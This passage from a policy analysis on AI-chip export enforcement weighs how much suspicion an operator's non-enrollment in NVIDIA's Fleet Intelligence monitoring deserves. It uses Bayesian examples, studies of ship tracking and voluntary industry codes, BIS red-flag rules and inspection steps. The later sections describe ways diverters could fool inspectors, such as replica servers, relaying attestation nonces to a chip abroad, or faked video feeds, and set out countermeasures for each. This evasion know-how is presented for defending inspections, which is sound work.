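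That argument was more reassuring when Fleet Intelligence was optional. NVIDIA has since made it a requirement for non-US neoclouds, and the same announcement introduced a new national security team led by a vice president for global intelligence. The team's members have worked in government, and their job includes dealing with the intelligence community. An honest operator in Jakarta that serves an Indonesian ministry could reasonably hesitate to send NVIDIA a continuous record of its machines.

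Finally, many operators simply haven't got around to it. The service is new, and installing the agent on thousands of older servers is tedious.

An officer should also consider which of these reasons are more common among diverters than among honest operators, since a reason equally common in both groups doesn't help tell them apart.

| Reason for staying out | Cost or obstacle | Is it more common among diverters? |
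|---|---|---|
| Unsupported chips | Obstacle | Perhaps slightly, because older chips have had longer to go missing |
| No outside connection | Obstacle | Probably not, but a diverter could claim it |
| Customer secrecy | Cost | Yes, if the secret customer is a prohibited one |
| Fear of hackers | Cost | No |
| Local law | Either | No, among operators in the same country |
| Distrust of US monitoring | Cost | Probably, because diverters are more likely to have Chinese customers |
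| Inertia | Small cost | No |

The Penang neocloud may lawfully rent a small number of chips to a company in Shanghai, and that customer may object to American tracking software. Operators with Chinese customers are therefore more likely to stay out of Fleet Intelligence, and they may also be more likely to divert chips. If the officer already suspects the neocloud because of its customers, its absence adds little evidence of diversion, since those customers may be the reason it stayed out.

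### How much suspicion silence adds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in suspicion. In its odds form, the officer starts with the odds that an operator diverts chips and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the operator diverts than if it does not:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

When the observation is that an operator has not enrolled, the likelihood ratio is

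share of diverters that stay out / share of honest operators that stay out

In the invented population of 2,000 operators, 60 divert chips, so the starting odds of diversion are 60 to 1,940, or about 1 to 32. While monitoring is optional, 80% of the honest operators and 95% of the diverters don't enroll. The likelihood ratio for not enrolling is therefore 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.19, and the odds become 57 to 1,552. Of the 1,609 operators that don't enroll, 57 divert chips, which is 3.5%. Before checking enrollment, the officer would have put the probability of diversion at 3% for any operator, so learning that one didn't enroll barely changes the estimate.

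Now suppose 95% of honest operators and 30% of diverters enroll. The likelihood ratio for not enrolling is 0.70 / 0.05, or 14. Only 139 operators don't enroll, and 42 of them, or 30%, divert chips. A list of those operators would be very useful to an agency with few inspectors, since nearly one visit in three would be to a diverter. But the other 97 companies on the list would be innocent.

The improvement comes mainly from more honest operators enrolling. The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of honest operators that stay out, whatever the diverters do. The table shows the best case for the officer, in which no diverter enrolls.

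| Honest operators that enroll | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Diverters among the silent operators, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 3.2% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 3.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 5.8% |
| 80% | 5 | 13% |
| 95% | 20 | 38% |
| 99% | 100 | 76% |

Even in this best case, about 97% of honest operators would have to enroll before most of those that hadn't enrolled were diverters. Fleet Intelligence is far from that level, covering roughly 1% of the chips Nvidia has sold since 2022. The share of operators could be higher, since a company counts as enrolled once it has a single server in the service, but the true figure today is probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

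The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. BIS chose five countries for its November rule because, in words Martin quotes, they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." If 10% of the operators in one of these countries divert chips, rather than 3%, a likelihood ratio of 14 would raise the share of diverters among silent operators to 61%, while a ratio of 1.19 would raise it to only 12%. Higher starting odds also put every honest company in the country under more suspicion. Rudometkin raised a similar concern, telling Martin that the new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region."

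Not taking part can also add to other evidence. Suppose BIS gets a tip about an operator, and such tips are ten times as common for diverters as for honest companies. The tip alone raises the probability that the operator is diverting chips from 3% to 24%. If the operator also doesn't take part in monitoring, the probability is 27% while monitoring is optional and 81% when 95% of honest operators take part. In the optional case, nearly all the suspicion comes from the tip, so an officer who cited the failure to take part as important corroboration would mislead readers of the file. Multiplying the ratios to get these combined figures assumes that the tip and the failure to take part are independent evidence, which they wouldn't be if the informant had mentioned the company only because it wasn't enrolled.

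### Why diverters start to enroll

Free software removes only one obstacle to reporting, and probably a minor one. It won't persuade a company that fears losing a government customer. A neocloud that buys directly from Nvidia has much more at stake in its partner status and chip supply. Faisal relays a report that Nvidia can take back chips it has allocated to a data center that falls behind schedule, so staying on good terms with Nvidia is worth a lot. Faster licensing would appeal mostly to companies about to apply for a license.

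Diverters want these things too, and they may also need repairs. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports that Huang told shareholders that smugglers cannot get Nvidia's support. If that is a serious problem for diverters, they have another reason to keep a respectable company as an Nvidia customer, perhaps to send in faulty chips under its name. But Huang probably overstates the difficulty, because researchers think hundreds of thousands of chips reached China, which suggests that many buyers manage without official repairs.

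Once failure to enroll becomes suspicious, a diverter has another reason to enroll. In Grossman's model this would help the authorities, because a seller who gives a full report reveals the truth. But a diverter can enroll only the servers it has kept, which reveals very little. The third and fourth rows of the table show what could happen among the same 2,000 operators as diverters learn to do this.

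| Situation | Honest operators that enroll | Diverters that enroll | Diverters among the silent operators | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollment brings only a dashboard | 20% | 5% | 57 of 1,609 (3.5%) | 1.19 |
| Enrollment brings partner status and supply | 95% | 30% | 42 of 139 (30%) | 14 |
| Most diverters imitate honest operators | 95% | 80% | 12 of 109 (11%) | 4 |
| Diverters enroll as readily as everyone else | 95% | 95% | 3 of 100 (3%) | 1 |

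In the last row almost every operator takes part, yet an officer learns nothing from a company's failure to enroll. High enrollment among honest operators is therefore necessary, but not enough, to make non-enrollment evidence of diversion. An officer who measured the ratio one year could easily overestimate it the next, because diverters would have had time to adjust.

A diverter can imitate an honest participant only if it still has some working chips to enroll. A broker that took delivery of 2,000 chips and shipped them all to China has none left to enroll, and any servers it rented for show would have the wrong serial numbers. Failure to enroll should therefore remain evidence of diversion by shell companies like this one, even after larger diverters have learned to enroll part of their fleets.

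### Not enrolling, enrolling in part, stopping and refusing

So far, "silent operator" has meant a company that never enrolled. Companies that enroll only some of their chips, stop reporting or refuse a direct request usually deserve more suspicion than these, because there are fewer innocent explanations for what they did.

A company that enrolls only some of its sites shows that it can install the agent and is willing to send Nvidia at least some data. A general objection to American monitoring therefore can't explain why it left the other sites out, but older chips or a single secretive customer could. In one version of the sales model in Milgrom's article, the buyer has time to consider only a few facts. The salesman presents the most favorable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact presented. By that logic, if a company enrolls three of its five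 sites, the officer should assume that it chose its three best.

Suspecting diversion is too harsh when the company had an ordinary reason for the order in which it enrolled its servers, such as starting with the newest. Gaps in reporting are more suspicious when convenience doesn't easily explain them. If 500 identical Blackwell servers arrived at one building in the same delivery and only 450 report, age, law and the building's network can't explain why the other 50 don't.

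A lapse occurs when an enrolled chip or site stops reporting. Because the chips have reported before, the company can't blame old hardware or a missing connection unless something has changed. But servers often stop reporting because of power cuts, repairs, failed updates and departing customers, so the length and pattern of a lapse matter more than the fact that it occurred.

Suppose that in a given month, 30% of honest operators and 36% of diverters have at least one server that stops reporting for a day. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, no better than for a company that never enrolled. If 1% of honest operators and 15% of diverters have 50 or more servers that stop reporting on the same night and don't resume for a month, the ratio is 15. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to estimate because the service is so new. Nvidia could start by calculating how often servers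 stop reporting at data centers that nobody suspects of diversion, such as its own.

Refusal after a direct request may be the strongest evidence of diversion. Inertia can't explain it, because someone at the company has to read the request and decide what to do. The officer can also make the request easy to meet. Even an honest company would have good reasons to refuse a demand for a complete inventory with customer details. But a request for one fresh attestation from each of 20 servers, picked by serial number from the purchase list, would reveal almost nothing about customers. If the company still has those servers and they support attestation, it could probably answer within a day.

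Honest companies will sometimes refuse even this, often on a lawyer's advice or because a contract forbids it. Most of them could offer something else, such as a visit by an auditor who looks at the 20 servers and leaves without any data. A diverter that no longer has the servers can't agree to any of these checks. The officer should therefore give much more weight to a refusal of every alternative than to a refusal to install one company's software.

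| What the company does | Innocent explanations that remain | Weight while monitoring is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Never enrolls | Nearly all of them | Very little |
| Enrolls some of its chips | Older chips, a restricted site, unfinished installation | Little, unless the missing chips are just like the others |
| Stops reporting briefly | Outages, updates, repairs | Very little |
| Stops reporting for weeks, on many servers at once | A sale, a move, a departing customer | Moderate until the company explains |
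| Refuses a narrow request but offers an alternative | Contracts, legal advice, distrust of Nvidia | Little |
| Refuses a narrow request and every alternative | Few | Considerable |

Even in the last row, the officer has evidence that the company is hiding something, but it may not be diversion. The company might have moved servers to a cheaper building without permission, or it might be renting out chips that it told its investors were idle.

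### Does Nvidia's requirement make silence more telling?

The November 2026 requirement should raise enrollment among honest neoclouds outside the United States. A company that stands to lose its chip supply can't use inertia as an excuse for not enrolling, and some customers will relax their contracts if their provider has to enroll. If Nvidia enforces the requirement strictly, honest enrollment might approach the 95% in the illustration. A non-US neocloud that still hadn't enrolled would then deserve close attention.

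Failure to take part is not yet evidence of diversion. Nvidia has announced no deadline, so a company that hasn't enrolled as of December 2026 may be waiting for instructions. A provider in Southeast Asia that has never sought Nvidia's partner title has not refused the condition attached to it. If the requirement doesn't cover a university, a telephone company or an American neocloud in Malaysia, it gives no new reason to suspect them for not enrolling.

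If Nvidia enforces the requirement, it may remove most of the silent companies from view. Suppose the requirement applied to all 2,000 operators in the illustration, and 95% of the honest ones and 30% of the diverters enrolled. If Nvidia stopped selling to the other 139, its customer list would have 1,861 companies, all enrolled. Only 18 of them, or 1%, would be diverters, down from 3%. Nvidia could truthfully report full participation and a cleaner customer base.

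There would still be 60 diverters, however. The 42 that left could try to buy from other Nvidia customers, as Megaspeed reportedly did. Losing Nvidia's supply would make diversion slower and more expensive, but an officer who looked only at Nvidia's customer list would find no silent companies to investigate. The 97 honest companies that left would also be buying from resellers, because of a strict customer or a local law, and buying that way might be enough to make some of them look suspicious.

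The requirement may also give diverters an easy way to stay on the list. If one data center is enough, nearly every company will enroll one, and the officer will learn almost nothing from whether a company takes part. The officer would have to check what share of each company's chips is enrolled. A company with 5,000 chips on its purchase list and 400 in Fleet Intelligence would meet Nvidia's requirement while leaving 4,600 chips unexplained.

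Nvidia could avoid much of this loss by telling BIS which companies it dropped for not enrolling, when, and how many chips they had bought. In the illustration, that would give BIS 139 names, 42 of them diverters, to compare with the sales records of server makers and resellers. If a company on the list had refused to enroll in March and bought 3,000 chips from a distributor in May, BIS would have a good reason to ask where those chips were. In the paragraph on Fleet Intelligence in its announcement, Nvidia promises to work with Congress and the Administration against smuggling but doesn't mention giving BIS those names.

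## Evidence from ship tracking and other voluntary schemes

The likelihood ratios in the chip examples use invented numbers. An analyst would need to know how often honest operators and diverters stay out of monitoring to replace them. A limited search found no study that compares participation in chip monitoring with later findings of diversion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the value of chip monitoring depends on how many of the relevant chips it covers, but leaves the question of coverage to other work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests tracking chips through firmware updates, but acknowledges that owners could choose not to install them.

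Probably no one has done such a study yet, because Fleet Intelligence is only months old, diversion cases take years to resolve, and Nvidia holds the enrollment records. The best evidence for now comes from studies of ships, chemical plants and laboratory games, where researchers have had more time and better data.

### Fishing vessels that go dark

Many ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder originally meant to prevent collisions. Researchers and governments later began using it to look for illegal fishing, although a crew that doesn't want to be seen can switch the transponder off. Export officials now hope to repurpose a dashboard built for data center managers in a similar way.

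*Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) searched 3.7 billion AIS messages, sent by fishing vessels from 2017 to 2019, for deliberate switch-offs. Signals also drop out for technical reasons, such as interference in crowded waters or a lack of satellites overhead. The researchers therefore kept only gaps of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in places where satellites normally pick up more than ten positions per vessel a day. The vessel also had to have sent at least 14 messages in the 12 hours before the gap.

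They tested this rule on labeled examples from another satellite company. The rule wrongly flagged 3.7% of the gaps that were not deliberate. Of all the gaps it flagged, 86% were deliberate.

In the full data, the rule flagged 55,368 switch-offs by 5,269 vessels. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one. The gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea, depending on how much of the longest gaps the researchers counted. The average gap lasted less than four days.

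Welch and colleagues then compared where vessels switched off their transponders with where they fished with them on. The best predictor of a switch-off was the presence of loitering refrigerated cargo ships, which can take a fishing vessel's catch at sea and help launder illegal fish into the market. Switch-offs also peaked at or just beyond 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing waters end. One vessel, the Oyang 77, switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside them.

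But crews also had lawful reasons to switch off AIS. Tuna boats did so in waters with many pirates, and trawlers did so over rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the grounds from competitors. When American trawlers off Alaska switched off AIS, US authorities still tracked them through a separate system whose signals competitors cannot receive. US-flagged vessels overall hid up to 8.3% of their time at sea, compared with 5.4% for Chinese ones. Ranking fleets by time hidden would therefore have placed the US fleet above the Chinese one, even though the waters off Alaska are among the most closely managed in the world.

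The researchers could not confirm which switch-offs were illegal, because the rules on AIS vary by region, flag and vessel size. So their data can't give a likelihood ratio, but they do limit how high it could be. Suppose 20 of every 100 vessels fish illegally, and all 20 go dark at least once. If 40 of the 100 go dark in total, then 20 of the 80 honest vessels do too, and the ratio is 100% to 25%, or 4. If only 5 of the 100 fish illegally, the ratio can't exceed about 2.7. Going dark at some point in three years is therefore fairly weak evidence of illegal fishing. A gap beside foreign waters, with a cargo ship waiting nearby, should be much stronger evidence.

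### How far the comparison with ships goes

An AIS gap resembles a lapse in chip monitoring more than a failure to enroll. Many ships must carry AIS, and a vessel that stops transmitting must have had a working transponder. Vessels that never carried one don't appear in the data. Welch and colleagues cite an estimate that vessels with AIS do 50 to 80% of the fishing more than 100 nautical miles from shore. If so, vessels without it do 20 to 50%, far more than the 6% or less that switch-offs hide. An analyst who studied only lapses among enrolled chips would miss even more, since so few chips are enrolled.

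The method for separating deliberate gaps from technical ones would work well for chips. An analyst could set aside any gap that was shorter than an ordinary repair, began when the whole site lost its connection, or came from a server that had always reported irregularly. If 50 servers reported every day for six months and then stopped for a month while 450 others in the same room kept reporting, none of these filters would exclude the gap. To learn how often the filters are wrong, the analyst would need a set of gaps whose causes an auditor had already established.

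A long gap in reporting should raise more suspicion about a chip than about a ship. A fishing vessel that stops broadcasting its position for a few days usually starts again, because its crew still wants to avoid collisions and sell fish. If someone has sold a server to a buyer in China, the buyer has no reason to let it resume reporting. Ships are also expected to move, while a license may require a chip to stay in one building.

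The Alaskan trawlers were hiding from rivals, not from their regulator. Export-control authorities could therefore ask whether an operator that refuses to enroll gives the same information to somebody else. An operator in Jakarta that won't send data to Nvidia might already report its inventory to an Indonesian ministry, and might agree to let BIS see those reports. If an operator hides its chips from everyone, there are fewer innocent explanations.

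Welch and colleagues propose using patterns of switch-offs to decide where to send patrols and which vessels to inspect in port. This is sensible because the evidence is too weak to prove a violation but good enough to guide a search.

### Chemical companies that joined a voluntary code

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program offers a direct test of whether companies that join a voluntary scheme behave better than those that stay out, which ship data can't show. The result gives little reason to treat joining as a sign of good behavior.

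The main US trade association for chemical makers started the program in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and other accidents had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt codes covering more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets and graded their own progress. The association didn't require outside checks. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

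King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the program's members with non-members using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each facility's toxic emissions, as listed in a federal inventory, by the toxicity of the chemicals and compared the total with the amount expected from a facility of that size in that line of business.

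Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. King and Lenox's model implies that a company with an average chance of membership in 1990, about 9%, would have had a chance of about 12% if its relative emissions had been one standard deviation higher. Dirtier companies had more to gain from the program because membership could help shield them from lawsuits and public criticism. King and Lenox warn that a code like this can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike.

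Membership didn't seem to make companies improve faster, either. In the main comparison, members' emissions relative to their peers improved more slowly each year than non-members' did, by about 6% of a standard deviation. After the program began in 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2.

These results don't prove that the program made its members worse. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left during the period, so that test relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier compared with other companies. The safer conclusion is that the program attracted more than its share of heavy polluters,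 with no sign that it sped up their progress.

Chip monitoring could also attract the operators it is meant to catch, because enrollment now reportedly brings partner status in Southeast Asia. If diverters were somewhat more likely to enroll than honest operators, as heavier polluters were in the chemical industry's scheme, then not enrolling would be slight evidence that an operator was not diverting chips.

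A chemical company could join Responsible Care just by making promises, so the comparison is weaker for signed evidence from the chips. The lesson therefore applies mainly to the parts of a report that the operator controls.

King and Lenox could measure how plants inside and outside the program behaved because federal law required all chemical plants above a certain size to report their emissions. Nobody has a similar record of diversion by operators inside and outside Fleet Intelligence, so if the service were attracting diverters, outside researchers would have no way to find out.

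### What made other codes work better

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a program that US nuclear power companies set up. The nuclear industry's safety institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator could carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that voluntary codes may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Chip monitoring has no such penalties yet, because Nvidia is the seller, not an outsider, and BIS lacks the information. Sending Nvidia's records to BIS would make the arrangement more like the nuclear one.

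After the study, Responsible Care changed its rules. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the research with directly helping the program achieve its promise. He adds that the more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance and discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

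### When a promise to self-police means something

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers lower penalties to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) found that such disclosures did, on average, identify facilities that would behave well afterward. Facilities that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less.

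Both effects were strong among facilities with clean compliance records, but the researchers found no evidence of either among facilities with worse records. The commitment was therefore a useful signal from the first group but apparently not from the second, and regulators seem to have reduced their scrutiny only where this was justified.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to self-regulate when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when the facilities had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement.

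This suggests that a licensing officer should consider an operator's history along with its enrollment. The officer could make fewer checks on an operator that has held export licenses for ten years without a violation and enrolled before Nvidia required it, because it resembles the facilities that kept their promises. An operator that BIS has already penalized, and that enrolls the week before it applies for a license, resembles the facilities that did not. The officer could give that operator no credit for enrolling until its chips have reported for some time.

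Many neoclouds have no history of either kind, and Megaspeed had none when Nvidia certified it. The environmental studies compare facilities that regulators already knew, so they are little help in judging a company that is a few weeks old. An officer could instead check the backgrounds of its directors and owners, though a company that plans to divert chips can hire directors with clean records.

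Pollution and diversion also differ in motive. A plant may release toxic gas because a valve failed or someone skipped a safety check, and a company that looks for such problems can fix them. Self-policing could similarly help a careless operator discover that it had moved 200 servers to an unlicensed building, but an operator that deliberately ships servers to China already knows about the violation. The violations that companies disclose to the environmental agency are typically minor and more often involve reporting than emissions. An officer can likewise expect operators to disclose mislabeled sites and late paperwork far more often than missing chips.

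### Whether officials are suspicious enough

Unraveling theory assumes that people treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender decided whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who had to respond without knowing what the sender had kept back.

Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. The researchers also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would respond, and their predictions were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough when senders disclosed nothing.

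Suppose each sender has a private number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and stays silent only if it is a 1 or a 2. Receivers should guess 1.5, the average, when a sender is silent. If they guess 2.5 instead, a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent than by telling the truth, so the receivers' overestimate encourages the silence to continue.

The finding about feedback applies to export control. An officer who decides not to worry about a silent operator will usually never learn whether that was right, because nobody checks, and could repeat the same mistake for years. BIS could partly correct this by asking officers to write down how likely they think diversion is before an investigation begins, then showing them the outcome.

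The finding that people trust silence too readily is much less useful. Senders in the game had information to reveal, while many chip operators have innocent reasons for not reporting. While monitoring is optional, an officer is right to barely react to silence. Treating the experiment as general advice to be more suspicious would lead officers to accuse honest companies.

### Collecting the evidence for chips

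BIS and Nvidia could eventually do the missing study by matching enrollment records to the results of investigations. They would need to know whether each operator was enrolled before anyone suspected it, since a company may sign up or drop out once it learns that it is under investigation. They would also need to analyze records from before and after Nvidia's November 2026 requirement separately.

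BIS's choice of whom to investigate could easily distort the result. Imagine 1,600 silent operators and 400 enrolled ones, with 3% of each group diverting chips, so silence is no evidence of diversion. If BIS investigates half of the silent operators and a tenth of the enrolled ones, it will find about 24 silent diverters and 1 enrolled one. Dividing these cases by the size of each group would make silent operators look about five times as likely to divert chips. Dividing by the number of operators investigated, 800 and 40, would remove the error, provided that BIS picked them at random within each group.

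Even a fair study would need many investigations. If 3% of operators divert chips, a random sample of 300 would contain about nine diverters. If 80% of honest operators are silent and diverters are no more likely to be silent, there would still be a 13% chance that all nine diverters were silent.

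## Following up on missing reports and deciding whether to require them

Until someone does that study, an officer who notices missing reports has to check with each company to find out why. Export law doesn't let the officer treat missing reports as proof of diversion, but it does require sellers to ask questions when something looks wrong. BIS can also penalize a foreign company for failing a check, even if nobody has shown that its chips are missing.

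### What counts as knowledge

BIS can fine a company for exporting a chip without a required license even if the company didn't know it needed one. But a seller is generally liable for a reseller's diversion of a chip only if it knew about it.

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, a company can "know" something without being certain of it, if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials can infer that awareness when the company consciously disregards facts it has or willfully avoids learning new ones.

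Suppose a clerk at a reseller notices that a buyer in Johor forwarded its last three orders to Hong Kong. If the clerk tells the sales manager, and the manager ships a fourth order without asking why, BIS could argue that the reseller knew about the diversion. BIS could make much the same argument if the manager had told staff not to look at forwarding addresses.

A red flag is a sign of possible diversion that obliges the exporter to inquire before going ahead. Avellar and Grunewald give two examples from BIS's guidance: orders that don't fit the buyer's stated needs, and configurations unsuited to the declared location. An exporter can usually take the customer's word, but if there is a red flag, it has to get a satisfactory explanation, hold the sale or take the matter to BIS. It can't avoid this duty by self-blinding, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing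 how they plan to use the chips.

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on the diversion of AI chips. Its red flags include a buyer with no history of importing such chips before the controls began in October 2022, and a data center that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run them. An exporter can check most of these red flags before a sale without monitoring software.

### Whether declining the software is a red flag

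The May 2025 guidance doesn't mention Fleet Intelligence because Nvidia announced it seven months later. But BIS's lists of red flags are only examples, and an older one, a customer declining routine installation, training or maintenance, is similar to declining Fleet Intelligence. A buyer who plans to ship a machine elsewhere has good reason to keep the seller's technicians away.

At today's enrollment rates, a buyer's decision not to enroll in Fleet Intelligence is very weak evidence of diversion, even though a free program that watches for overheating resembles routine maintenance. Most buyers of expensive machines accept help with installation, so refusing it is unusual, but very few have enrolled in Fleet Intelligence. If declining the software were a red flag on its own, sellers would have to question nearly every customer, and the questions would soon become a formality.

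Declining monitoring can still be a red flag in a particular sale. Suppose the neocloud in Penang promises monitoring to get a license, takes delivery, and then gives three different reasons in a month for not installing the agent. The changing reasons are more suspicious than the failure to install it. A seller should ask why a customer declined, write down the answer and check it against the rest of the order. BIS could remove some of the uncertainty by listing refusal as a red flag in its guidance, preferably only for buyers whose chips support monitoring and who refuse every other way of checking.

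### What Nvidia must do when chips stop reporting

Suppose 50 servers in Johor stop reporting on the same night, and their owner has another 200 on order from Nvidia. The lapse could well be a red flag for the new order, so Nvidia should ask what happened before shipping it. But the lapse doesn't give Nvidia knowledge of a diversion, because a power failure or a departing customer could explain it.

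If Nvidia learns that the 50 servers are in China, it cannot repair them or help to resell them. The regulations forbid a company to sell, finance, transport or service an item when it knows that someone has violated the export rules in connection with that item. Nvidia would also have a hard time defending the shipment of the other 200.

Nvidia has no general duty under the regulations to tell BIS about a customer's lapse, although a license condition could impose one. The company could therefore comply by canceling an order without telling BIS, which is a large gap in a system that depends on Nvidia's records.

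It is less clear what Nvidia knows about a lapse recorded in its database that no employee has looked at. BIS would struggle to show awareness from one unread entry among 100,000 chips. Switching off alerts for big customers, or keeping the compliance team away from the data, would look like willful avoidance. Nvidia's safest course is to set written thresholds, such as 50 chips that have not reported for a week, and have somebody review every case that crosses them.

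The seller often doesn't hold the data. If Dell is selling the 200 new servers, Dell has the duty to inquire, but it can't see that the last 50 stopped reporting unless Nvidia tells it. A contract between the two companies could require Nvidia to do so, provided the customer consents to sharing the data.

Nvidia may also have to keep these records for a Senate inquiry. At the December 3 hearing, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, promised to demand that Nvidia preserve all documents related to the inquiry, "no matter how tangential" the company thought them (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That demand would very likely cover a log showing when a suspected smuggler's chips stopped reporting.

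### From a gap to a visit

The Johor company has 10,000 chips, of which 2,000 don't report. All 2,000 are Hoppers, and most are at a site whose customer forbids outside connections. An officer could take the following steps, stopping as soon as one settles the matter.

1. Rule out ordinary causes. The officer checks whether Fleet Intelligence supports the chips, whether the whole site lost its connection, and whether the removal log shows repairs or sales. This takes a few hours at a desk.
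2. Ask for an explanation. A letter should list the serial numbers and set a deadline, perhaps ten working days, and ask for evidence such as repair tickets or the customer's contract.
3. Request a live attestation. The officer picks serial numbers at random and sends a fresh nonce for each one. Fleet Intelligence can't attest Hoppers, but the company can run Nvidia's separate toolkit and send back the signed replies.
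4. Ask for a video walkthrough. The officer directs an employee with a camera to particular racks, and has the employee do something unscripted, such as holding up a code.
5. Ask for some of the chips. The company has a day or two to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which checks them and sends them back.
6. Visit, with the purchase list in hand and as little notice as possible.

Researchers disagree about the methods in the middle of this list. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective and video as moderately effective. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), favors latency-based location checks backed by physical inspections. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that video and mail-in inspections aren't secure enough.

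CSET's doubts about video seem justified when officials already suspect a company. Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that a company could replace a live feed with an AI-generated one, and suggest using cameras that sign their footage. But a video walkthrough is good enough to settle a routine question, such as whether 60 spare chips are in a storeroom.

Return requests are harder to judge. The short deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country, but a courier can fly a box from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. Chips held abroad could therefore arrive within a 48-hour deadline, and possibly within 24 hours. The embassy also needs secure storage and staff who can recognize a swapped serial number. But a return request doesn't require a network connection or access to the site, so it may be the best option for the closed site in Johor if the customer won't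 let inspectors in.

The order of these steps should change when there is evidence that chips are being moved. The letter's ten-day deadline is a courtesy, but a dishonest company can use the time to prepare. If a tip includes a shipping date, the officer should skip the letter and visit the site.

### How many chips to check

The officer doesn't need to check all 2,000 silent chips. If a share *p* of them is missing and the officer checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

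1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 10% are missing, 29 checks give 1 − 0.9^29, or about 95%.

| Missing chips among the 2,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 29 |
| 100 (5%) | 59 |
| 20 (1%) | 299 |

These figures are slightly too high, because the formula allows for picking the same chip twice.

The officer has to pick individual chips rather than servers, because a diverter ships whole servers. Checking all 32 chips in four eight-chip servers is less work than finding 29 chips in 29 places, but if a tenth of the servers are gone, four servers picked at random have only a 34% chance of including a missing one.

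If the company produces all 29 chips, the officer can be fairly confident that fewer than 200 of the 2,000 are missing, but a diverter who sold 40 would probably have passed. If the company can't produce one of the 29, the best single estimate is that about 70 are missing, but the true figure could easily be 5 or 300. The officer should then draw a larger sample. Deciding before the draw what will count as a failure also helps. Otherwise a company can explain away each missing chip as a repair, and an officer who found the first two explanations true will be inclined to accept the third.

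### Dummy servers and signed replies

Prosecutors describe non-working replica servers in the Super Micro indictment, which suggests that inspectors can miss a lot during a visit. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. They recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, check labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works.

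Signed chip responses would have made the alleged deception much harder, because a replica can't produce them. An inspector who asked 29 servers for signed responses would have learned within an hour that something was wrong.

But a signature proves only that the genuine chip is running somewhere. Suppose the real server is in Shenzhen and still connected to the internet. The inspector gives the nonce to an employee in Johor, a program forwards it to Shenzhen, and a signed reply that passes every cryptographic check appears on a screen next to the replica.

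An inspector can guard against this by unplugging the building's outside connection and repeating the request. A chip that still responds is probably in the building, unless the company has hidden a second connection. The inspector could also cut the power to one server and confirm that its replies stop. Timing the replies might help too, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Johor. A forwarded reply would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip, while a chip at the other end of a cable would need almost none. This test works only if the chip signs quickly and always takes about the same time.

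All of this assumes that the key has stayed in the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract it, and a replica with the copied key could then pass as the original. They propose identifying each chip by small variations in its hardware instead, a method that re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, although only in small tests. For now, the extraction risk is a reason to look inside a few servers as well as requesting signatures.

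A visit or a signature doesn't help with a building the officer doesn't know about. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities in the 1980s, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. For the same reason, an inspector in Johor should bring the purchase list.

### When nobody can complete the check

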